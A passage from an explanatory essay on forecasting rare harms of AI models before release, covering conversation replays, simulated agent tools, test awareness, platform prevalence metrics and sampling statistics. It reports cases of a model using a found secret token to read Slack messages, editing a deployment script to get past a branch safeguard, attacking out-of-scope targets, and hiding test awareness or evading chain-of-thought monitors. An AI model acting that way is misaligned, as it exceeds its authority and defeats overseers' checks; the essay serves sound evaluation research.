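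The traditional tests also show why a developer shouldn't assume that a model failed to recognise a test just because it didn't mention it. In one test of literature questions, the monitors found no verbalised awareness and no metagaming in 300 runs, yet the detector, when asked, classed 99.7% of them as tests. GPT-5.2 could clearly recognise the test, but its reasoning never mentioned it, so we can't tell whether it noticed at the time.

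The average for the scheming tests also combines very different rates. A single test about sabotaging safety evaluations accounted for roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.2 showed verbalised awareness in 43.7% of those runs but in none of the runs from eight other scheming tests. The zeros for capability tests are unsurprising, because the monitor was looking for talk of alignment evaluations, and a model solving a mathematics problem has no reason to think it is in such an evaluation.

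Because awareness matters most if it changes what a model does, Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how strongly metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but 0.08 in live traffic and 0.05 in replays. These scores depend on how the monitor read the chain of thought, so they don't prove that the model would have acted differently without such thoughts. Proving that would require an experiment that removed the clues and left the task unchanged.

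### Simulating an agent's tools

Agent tasks give a model many more chances to detect a replay. A coding agent may list files, run programs and query servers for hours, and any result that contradicts an earlier one could reveal that the environment is fake. Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. They sampled at random from tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, so their results may not apply to work that depends on systems they couldn't reconstruct.

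Their tool simulator, which ran on GPT-5.4, had four aids that reduced guesswork. Without them, it would have had to invent every result, including the contents of files it had not been given.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to find out why a nightly build is failing. The candidate model begins by listing the files and running the tests. The simulator has a copy of the code from the time of the original task, including uncommitted files, so it can run these commands in an isolated container and return the real output.

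The candidate then queries the build server, which timed out during the original run. The simulator has access to that run and can return the same timeout. If the candidate sends a slightly different query, the simulator can adapt the original result. Next, the candidate looks up a ticket in the company's tracking system. The simulator has read-only access to network services, so it can read the ticket without changing it. Finally, the candidate uses a tool that didn't appear in the original run. The simulator can search a database of tool calls from other conversations to see what this tool's results usually look like.

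Reproducing failures such as the timeout matters because agents often misbehave when a tool unexpectedly fails. If everything worked in the simulation, the candidate would have less reason to look for workarounds, and the forecast would probably be too low.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same task, in random order. Both endings followed the same prefix, and the judge had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and combining them helped more.

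A judge with no skill would also score 50%, so this result is convincing only if the judge is capable. Over eight rounds, the researchers had agents improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, so each faced a better opponent. The judge also did well when the simulator lacked its aids. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original tasks and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the judge could have used differences in the two models' style as well as flaws in the tool results. This makes the score more convincing, although a more capable judge might still find clues that this one missed.

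Unlike the judge, the candidate has no real run for comparison, which makes its task harder. But it can investigate, for instance by sending a server an odd request and checking whether the answer makes sense. The judge sees only the checks that the candidate happened to make.

An unrealistic replay can make a forecast wrong even if the model does not suspect it is being tested. In the ChatGPT study, the replay greatly underestimated calculator hacking, probably because the software differed from the live product, and there is no sign that GPT-5.4 suspected a test. Comparing misbehaviour rates in replays and real runs gives better evidence about a forecast than the judge's score, because the forecast depends on those rates. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal coding tasks, the rates in each category were similar to those in the real runs.

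### GPT-6 Astra on internal coding tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing Astra. It chose past coding tasks by its staff in which the agent had used at least one tool and the state of the workspace could be recovered. Each model wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 tasks, using the production version of the Codex software. A monitor then read the chain of thought and rated the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor found no behaviour at severity 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

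| Result in the replay | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 flags | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks with severity 1 or 2 flags | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks with signs of evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra had 53% fewer severity 3 flags. Because there were so few flags, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

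In one severity 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Neither case could have arisen in a crude simulation, because each depended on a detail of the environment, the first on a token the agent could find and the second on a script that blocked the deployment.

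Astra showed signs of being aware of the test more than three times as often as Sol, so this flaw in the simulation won't cancel out when the two models are compared. Astra's 9.6% amounts to about 5,200 tasks, while the models differ by only 39 severity 3 flags. If awareness led Astra to avoid a flag in fewer than 1% of those tasks, that alone could account for the difference.

OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model showed signs of awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol in the remaining tasks, so awareness that appeared in its reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and the tests on GPT-5.2 had already shown that a model may not mention a test in its reasoning even when it could easily identify one. The result is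 good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in these tasks, but it would be stronger if unspoken awareness could be ruled out.

In the original traffic, 0.76% of the tasks showed signs of awareness, about a thirteenth of Astra's rate in the replay. Several models produced that traffic, so the gap could exist because Astra recognized the simulator or because Astra mentions tests more often than other models, even in live use. Sol's replay rate was also several times higher than the original rate, which suggests that the simulator is at least partly responsible. Measuring awareness in Astra's own live coding work and then replaying Astra on those same tasks would separate the two causes.

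Because the original traffic came from a mix of models, OpenAI considers another measure more informative about evaluation awareness than the 9.6%. It had GPT-5.6 Sol judge pairs of real and replayed runs. Sol picked Astra's replayed run as the real one 42.6% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

That argument isn't fully convincing, because the mix of models affects the judge's task too. Sol was comparing Astra's work with another model's, so it may have responded to Astra's style rather than to the fake tool results. More importantly, Sol's ability to pick out a replay when shown both versions measures realism, but doesn't show what Astra noticed during the task. The fall from 49.5% to 42.6% also doesn't show that the simulator got worse between the two studies, since the judge, the candidate and the tasks had all changed.

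OpenAI also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in the replay and in production, and says this adds to its confidence in the method. This can be true despite the large gap in awareness, because a model may write that a server looks fake without reasoning about how someone will grade its work. If Astra often wrote such remarks but seldom reasoned about grading, it is less likely that it behaved well to get a good grade.

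Low metagaming would be less reassuring about carelessness, so the awareness figure remains relevant. An agent that thinks a database is fake may delete it without thinking about grades, and the replay would then make the agent look more dangerous than it is.

Metagaming also covers thoughts that have no effect on behaviour. OpenAI has a narrower category, oversight gaming, for cases where the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Oversight gaming is closer to what a developer needs to know, but OpenAI measured it only in its designed alignment tests, not in the replay. Even this measure can't establish that the reasoning caused the action, because the monitor has to infer that from the chain of thought.

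### Designed tests and newer models

Despite these doubts, Astra seems to have suspected a test less often in the replay than in tests designed by outside groups. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, placed Astra in six artificial environments, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had so little time. The replay's rate of 9.6% is much lower, although the two can't be compared exactly because the tasks and monitors differed.

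The UK government's AI Security Institute encountered the opposite problem. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which language models simulated all the tool results. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognized that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute doesn't yet know how much these suspicions influenced Astra's actions.

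A developer also cannot assume that a model is right when it describes its surroundings as fake. According to the institute, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their authorised tasks. A model that believes it is being tested during live work is usually mistaken, and that belief can itself be a hazard. The rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's original traffic, about one task in 130, is therefore worth monitoring for safety as well as for use as a baseline.

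The trend continued with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being evaluated.

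The evidence doesn't fully support that prediction for replay. A model's awareness depends heavily on the test, as GPT-6 Astra's results show, and a replayed chat without tools may contain nothing for even a very perceptive model to notice. Agent replays are at more risk of detection as models improve, because a more capable model can investigate its environment more thoroughly. If models also reveal less in their reasoning, developers will learn less from verbalised awareness and metagaming, and will depend more on measures that don't require an honest chain of thought, such as side-by-side judging and comparisons between a model's actions in replays and in live work.

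## Counting rare harms

Even if a candidate model behaves in a replay exactly as it would with live users, the developer still has to estimate a rate from a small number of bad replies. Half of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked appeared in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 live replies from GPT-5.4. At such low rates, the unit of counting, the sample size and the grader's mistakes can each change the estimate severalfold. Social media companies faced these problems earlier.

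### How Meta and YouTube count

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the prevalence of several kinds of forbidden content. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that the company samples content, labels what violates its rules, and reports views of violating content as a share of all content views. YouTube calls its version of this metric the violative view rate.

Both companies count views because, as Facebook (2019) put it, content does its harm by being seen. A few posts spread very fast while others go unseen for years, so a count of posts would give a viral video the same weight as one that nobody watched. Usually only one person reads each chatbot reply, so counting replies comes close to counting views.

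*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube samples views to estimate its violation rate. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, with a fifth band for views of videos that have no score yet. It samples thousands of views a day across the five bands, and trained reviewers judge the videos. YouTube then combines the five violation rates, weighting each by its band's share of all views. Every day it revises how many views to take from each band, using the results of the previous 90 days.

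Barnett, a statistician at MIT, found the method sound. Google paid for his assessment, and he didn't examine the classifier, the quality of the reviewers' judgements or the underlying data. He lists a rate of 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which seems to be a slip. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024.

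Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has figures up to the second quarter of 2026. The three that changed most were these:

| Share of views | End of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

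Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to world events. Even the lowest of these rates, 70 per 100,000, is well above most of the rates OpenAI tries to forecast, so platforms have the easier statistical problem.

Platforms still have trouble telling a change in content from a change in labelling. Reported nudity on Instagram rose in the second quarter of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the rise to better measurement and says views of such content had not increased. In the next quarter, several rates rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) largely attributes to new reviewer training and workflows. At the end of the year, Instagram's nudity rate rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity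 Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again links the increase to how reviewers label the samples. An AI developer whose forecast missed by that much might well blame the model, even if the cause was a change in labelling.

The measured rate of a harm also depends on how the written rules define it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context, so a cruel private joke between classmates probably won't appear in the figure. A low rate can mean that a harm is rare or that the definition leaves out cases that are hard to judge.

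### Replies, conversations and users

Suppose a model gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000, or 0.01%. If each user receives 200 replies and failures strike independently, the share of users who get at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

The same model therefore fails in one reply out of 10,000 and affects one user in 50. A developer can compare two models using either rate, but someone who wants to know how many people a product will harm needs the per-user rate.

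Independence is a strong assumption, because failures tend to cluster. A user who spends an evening trying to get abusive text out of a chatbot may get ten harmful replies, while thousands of others get none. If each affected user receives ten harmful replies on average, the share of users affected drops from 2% to 0.2%. Neither the rate per reply nor a replay that takes one reply from each conversation shows which case holds. To find out, the developer has to group live traffic by user, which requires some link between conversations and accounts.

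In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the measurement system that Pinterest runs every day. They define "user reach" as the share of daily users who see at least one violation, and suggest sampling users first and then sampling each user's views. They leave the details to future work, which suggests that user reach is harder to measure even for a platform with a mature system.

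OpenAI published user-level estimates in October 2025, though they describe the state of the users, not the quality of the replies. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 1.2 million of the more than 800 million at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

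The second pair of figures shows that the signs cluster among particular users. If each user sent 20 messages a week and the signs were scattered at random, 0.01% of messages would involve about 0.2% of users, roughly three times the share OpenAI reported. People in crisis presumably send many such messages. OpenAI also warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

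### The smallest rate an audit can find

When Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate, they had to decide how rare a failure their audit could reliably find. Their calculation uses 700,000 live conversations, a threshold of 10 appearances, and a 5% total risk of missing any of up to ten new types of failure.

Spread over ten types, a 5% risk leaves 0.5% for each. The detection limit is then the rate θ at which a failure would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

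P(fewer than 10 hits in 700,000 | θ) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events, the number of hits follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and this condition holds when the expected number of hits is about 20. So

θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

or about 3 per 100,000. The allowance for ten types costs little, because with a single type the limit would still be 2.2 per 100,000. The size of the sample matters much more. A replay of 200,000 prefixes, judged by the same standard, has a limit of 10 per 100,000.

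If the audit detects only half of the instances of a new failure, the failure has to be twice as common for the audit to find 10 instances, which raises the limit to nearly 6 per 100,000. An audit that groups strange replies into themes may detect less than half if the instances don't resemble one another.

Finding a failure takes fewer cases than measuring how often it occurs. With K cases, chance alone gives the estimated rate a relative error of about 1/√K, so a developer needs 100 cases to reduce the error to 10%. If the failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, finding 100 cases requires more than three million replies.

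### When most of the flags are false

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Now take a harm with a true rate of 4 per 100,000 and a grader that catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless replies (its false-positive rate). This would be an excellent grader by most standards. In 100,000 replies it produces

4 × 0.9 + 99,996 × 0.0001 ≈ 3.6 + 10.0 = 13.6 flags

The measured rate is more than three times the true one, and about three quarters of the flags are false. The missed cases affect the measured rate far less. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest. When a harm is rare, false positives cause most of the error, so the team tunes its language-model grader mainly to avoid them.

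The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. If m is the measured rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

true rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.000136 − 0.0001) / (0.9 − 0.0001), which is again 4 per 100,000. But the formula subtracts two numbers of similar size, so a small error in f can cause a large error in the result. If f is really 0.010%, a developer who estimates it at 0.012% will get a corrected rate of 1.8 per 100,000, and one who estimates it at 0.008% will get 6.2. To estimate f to within about 10%, reviewers would have to find around 100 false positives, which means checking about a million harmless replies.

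Having people read the flagged replies takes much less work. A million replies would produce about 136 flags, and discarding the false ones would leave 36 real cases, close to the true 40. The cases the grader missed would still be missing, but they can lower the estimate by only a tenth. Human reviewers also make mistakes. For its *precision metric*, a related measure of the share of its removals that were correct, Meta may use two reviewers for a sample and a third to settle disagreements.

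False positives also make changes in the true rate harder to see. If the next model doubles the true rate from 4 to 8 per 100,000, flags rise by only 26%, from 13.6 to 17.2, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

OpenAI's graders must be better than this for some harms. Williams and colleagues measured unsafe self-harm replies at 3.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's live traffic. Since that figure includes every false alarm, the grader's false-positive rate in this category can't be much higher than 0.0037%. That is an impressively low upper limit for an automatic grader, but most of the 3.7 could still be false alarms.

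Pinterest applies the correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels is as large as the changes Pinterest wants to detect. Dobi and colleagues insist on estimating grader errors from a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, since a convenient test set may contain easier cases. They also report that experts who review Pinterest's false positives typically find borderline material just inside the rules. If chatbot graders make similar mistakes, a rise in false flags may still indicate that replies are getting worse, even if they don't break the rule in question.

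### Looking harder at risky traffic

Sampling all conversations equally seems wasteful if most are harmless. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, such as YouTube's five bands, samples the risky ones more heavily, and then weights each group by its true size. Williams and colleagues mention stratified sampling as a way for future replays to estimate rarer failures.

The gain can be disappointing. Take the harm with a true rate of 4 per 100,000 again, a perfect grader, and a budget of 100,000 labels. A cheap filter marks 1% of the traffic, and that 1% contains 80% of the harm. In the marked part, the rate is 320 per 100,000. In the rest it is about 0.8. The estimate for all traffic is

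0.01 × (rate in marked sample) + 0.99 × (rate in unmarked sample)

A uniform sample would contain about four harmful replies, for a relative error of 50%. Splitting the labels evenly raises the number of harmful replies to about 160 but lowers the error only to 32%, not below 10% as one might expect from the larger count.

| Plan | Labels on marked traffic | Labels on the rest | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
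| Uniform sample | 1,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| Even split | 50,000 | 50,000 | 32% |
| Best possible split | about 17,000 | about 83,000 | 27% |

The unmarked traffic causes nearly all of the remaining error. It contains a fifth of the harm, but labeling 50,000 replies there finds only 0.4 cases on average. About two times in three, the grader finds none, and the estimate comes out near 3.2 per 100,000 with no sign that it is too low. If the grader finds one case, that reply represents so much traffic that the estimate jumps to about 5.2. The best plan therefore uses most of the labels on this traffic, even though it looks safe.

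Improving the filter reduces the error far more than improving the split. If the marked 1% of traffic contained 99% of the harm, an even split would bring the error down to about 10%. But a developer can confirm that a filter catches 99% of the harm only by searching the unmarked traffic for what it missed, which is the work the filter was meant to avoid.

Barnett's figures for a hypothetical day on YouTube show a similar modest gain. With 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.20%, the five bands give a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample. The lowest-risk band still receives more than half of the sample. Dividing the scored videos into eight bands instead of four lowers the error only to 0.052.

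Pinterest samples each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, instead of using fixed bands. It then weights each item in the estimate by the inverse of that probability. Across three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that this method narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. When they made sampling depend very heavily on the risk score, the margin was nearly three times as wide as with the moderate setting, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

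They also made the risk score less accurate on purpose, and the estimates became noisier but stayed correct on average. This is an advantage over using the filter itself as the measure. A developer could use an old, mediocre classifier to choose prefixes for a new model and still get an unbiased rate, as long as every prefix has some chance of being selected.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Stratified sampling still works only if the sample contains some harmful replies. Two other methods use the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth.

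Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer from the model. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

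Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. The copy produces many harmful answers, and each one counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

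Here x is an answer from the unsafe copy, p(x) is the probability that the original would write it, q(x) is the probability that the copy would, and h(x) is 1 if a grader calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a harmful answer, that answer adds a thousandth to the count of harmful answers.

This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no cases. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack. It also depends on the unsafe copy failing in the same ways as the original. If the original fails in a way that the copy seldom does, the estimate will usually be too low.

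Their results on wording are a good argument for using real conversations, which contain the phrasings people actually use. They had another model reword each request 25 times, with none of the rewordings designed to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the risk that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A test writer who picks one phrasing can therefore misjudge the risk users will encounter by several orders of magnitude.

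Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict the worst result among 100,000 prompts after testing only 1,000. They estimate the probability that each tested prompt elicits the harmful behaviour, then measure how this probability grows among the riskiest prompts and extend the trend to the larger set.

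Let Q(n) be the risk of the worst prompt in a sample of n. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a risk of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has a risk of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a risk of around one in 460, and then 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, around one in 60. The forecast can be made even if none of the first 1,000 prompts has ever produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so the forecast is sensitive to which ten those happen to be.

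The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the main comparison, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but isn't quite the risk that matters. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for dangerous keywords. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

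An estimate that is off by a factor of ten would be poor for a common harm, but it may be enough to predict whether a rare failure will happen at all after release. The main gap is that neither method has been tested on deployment traffic. Jones and colleagues had a model write their prompts and drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the test and deployment sets differed only in size. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. Angell and colleagues used short, single requests and models that don't reason before answering. A developer could combine the two methods with replay by estimating the risk of each real prefix instead of sampling one reply from it. The mathematics allows this, but it would take considerable compute.

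### Searching by the user's mood

All of these methods need a grader, which in turn needs a description of the harm. When nobody has described the harm yet, the developer needs another way to choose which conversations to review first. OpenAI has tried using the user's mood. Sheahan reported that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

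That is a weak filter. In the stratified example, harm was 80 times as common in the marked traffic as in traffic as a whole, and even that filter helped only moderately. A factor of two would hardly improve an estimate of prevalence. In a search for unknown failures, though, the mood has an advantage over any classifier trained on known harms, because people also get annoyed by failures that no one has named.

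In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The assistant confidently described a weaker earthquake elsewhere, then insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. A grader looking at only the first reply would have seen a specific answer with sources. The user's repeated objections showed that the sources were out of date.

The search found another case partly by luck. A user wanted help rewriting a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and the assistant first advised against it but then produced a polished version. The search picked out this conversation because the message was full of distress, which the model wrongly attributed to the user. It would have missed a scammer who sounded calm and satisfied. Users who get what they want from a harmful reply have no reason to complain, so this search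 is likely to be worst at finding misuse.

Sheahan also tested how well different models judge such conversations, using a set labeled by human experts that had a higher share of problems than usual. GPT-5 found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 did better than the older o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to the experts'. The models then sorted the failures they had found in traffic from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and found differences that users had already complained about, such as GPT-5's colder tone. This is reassuring about the judges, but it doesn't show that they can find problems people haven't already noticed.

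The search depends on how users react to the model's replies. Nobody reacts to a simulated reply, so the search can't run on a replay and finds only the failures of a model already in use.

### Failures that occur once in ten million

Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of ten million. A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing even one instance. The developer would have to replay 200 million conversations to expect 20 instances, the standard that Williams and colleagues set for their audit. Yet a product that handles a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 of these failures in that time.

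More computing power would not solve this by itself. A grader that is wrong once in 100,000 replies would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. A filter could narrow the search, but it would have to recognise the dangerous conversations in advance, and it could not be trained on examples of a failure that has never happened. Extrapolation requires prompts that come at least somewhat close to causing the failure. If the danger depends on an ability the old model lacked, users may never have asked for anything that would bring it out, and Williams and colleagues accept that even reweighted samples would then not be enough.

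Purpose-built tests avoid the problem by creating the situation directly. Testers who worry that a model could help with a biological weapon ask it for that help persistently and in many ways, rather than waiting for such a request to appear in a random sample. Jones and colleagues point out, however, that a search for the worst prompt can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. These tests don't measure how often a failure occurs in use either. But if a single occurrence would be unacceptable, the developer can fix the model or add a safeguard without knowing whether to expect one a month or one a year.

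## Who and what is missing from the sample

The methods for measuring rare harms work only if every conversation has some chance of entering the sample. But developers leave out whole groups of users and kinds of use, often for good reasons. If the rate of harm in the missing conversations differs from the rate in the rest, the estimate will have selection bias.

A larger sample doesn't correct for missing traffic. Suppose a model gives harmful replies at a rate of 10 per 100,000 in the sampled traffic and 30 per 100,000 in the missing traffic, which makes up 30% of all use. The true rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 per 100,000. A replay of 100,000 sampled conversations would give an estimate of 10, plus or minus about 3 from chance. With a million conversations, the estimate would still be 10 but the margin would shrink to about 1, so the developer would be more confident in an estimate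 that is too low.

A newer sample doesn't correct selection bias if it leaves out the same people as the old one. A newer sample does fix distribution shift, which happens when people start sending different things after the developer collected the old one.

If a share e of all use is missing, and its harm rate is k times that of the rest, then

true rate / estimated rate = 1 + e × (k − 1)

In the example this is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. The table shows the same ratio for other cases.

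| Share of use left out | Missing use has half the harm rate | 3 times the rate | 10 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 |

An error of 1.6x is about as large as the typical error in OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts, but the published figures would not show it, because Williams and colleagues filtered the live traffic in the same way as the prefixes. Forecast and outcome can agree closely while both miss the same people. Comparisons between two models are safer. If including the missing traffic would raise both models' rates by a factor of 1.6, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would change if the new model differs from the old one mainly in the missing traffic, for example in how it handles attached files.

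### What OpenAI left out

The table lists what Williams and colleagues excluded from their ChatGPT study. The right-hand column is partly guesswork because they don't report how the excluded conversations differ from the rest or their share of the traffic.

| Excluded | What the sample may lack as a result |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | The habits of more cautious users |
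| Temporary Chats | Questions that people don't want in their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Office work |
| API traffic | Use through other companies' products, some of it automated |
| Codex traffic | Agents that edit files and run commands |
| Conversations with attached files | Questions about documents and images |
| OpenAI staff | Probably little |
| Models other than the Thinking versions | Quick answers without much reasoning |

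The bias can go in either direction and probably differs by harm. People may well ask for more sexual content in Temporary Chats than elsewhere, and for less on company accounts. But on company accounts, the model may have more chances to claim that it has finished work it hasn't done. A developer therefore needs a separate k for each category of harm.

File attachments were excluded because of technical limits, not privacy. Their absence matters especially for honesty, because a model asked to summarize a long attached contract could invent a clause. In its July 2026 forecasts for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still left out multimodal conversations, which include images or other media as well as text.

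The largest gap may come from the choice of models. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, like those in ChatGPT's Instant mode, to capture "the vast majority of usage". If people used ChatGPT similarly a few months earlier, the study of Thinking models describes only a minority of ChatGPT's replies. The GPT-5.6 forecasts have a similar gap because they cover Sol but not the cheaper Terra and Luna. On the hard cases about gore, Luna failed 41.5% of the time and Sol 29.2%, so a forecast for Sol may be a poor guide to what Luna's users will see.

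The sample also lacks customers who run coding agents on their own systems. They appear neither in the ChatGPT study, which excluded OpenAI's staff, nor in the replays of coding tasks, which used only staff. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra could help show how much those customers' rates differ, but only after release.

### Conversations that never took place

Some conversations are missing because the earlier model's refusals prevented them. A refused request can still enter a replay, because the prefix ends with the user's message, but the sample can't include what the user would have asked next if the model had complied. It also doesn't include later conversations from people who gave up after a few refusals and went to another product.

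A large public collection suggests that this could matter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from a website where visitors could try 25 models, and ran a moderation filter over every message. The table compares three of the models.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 |
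| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 |

Visitors sent flagged messages to Vicuna-33B eight times as often as to Llama-2-13B-chat, which almost never complied with them. People looking for forbidden material may have favored a model that supplied it. Compliance can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna-13B also complied most of the time and received few such messages, although it was the website's default model and ordinary visitors may have lowered the flagged share of its messages. A few very persistent people could also have sent much of Vicuna-33B's flagged traffic. Whatever the reason, the share of flagged messages varied widely between models on the same website. If a candidate model refuses less than its predecessor, prefixes from the predecessor's traffic may contain too few of the requests that the candidate will attract.

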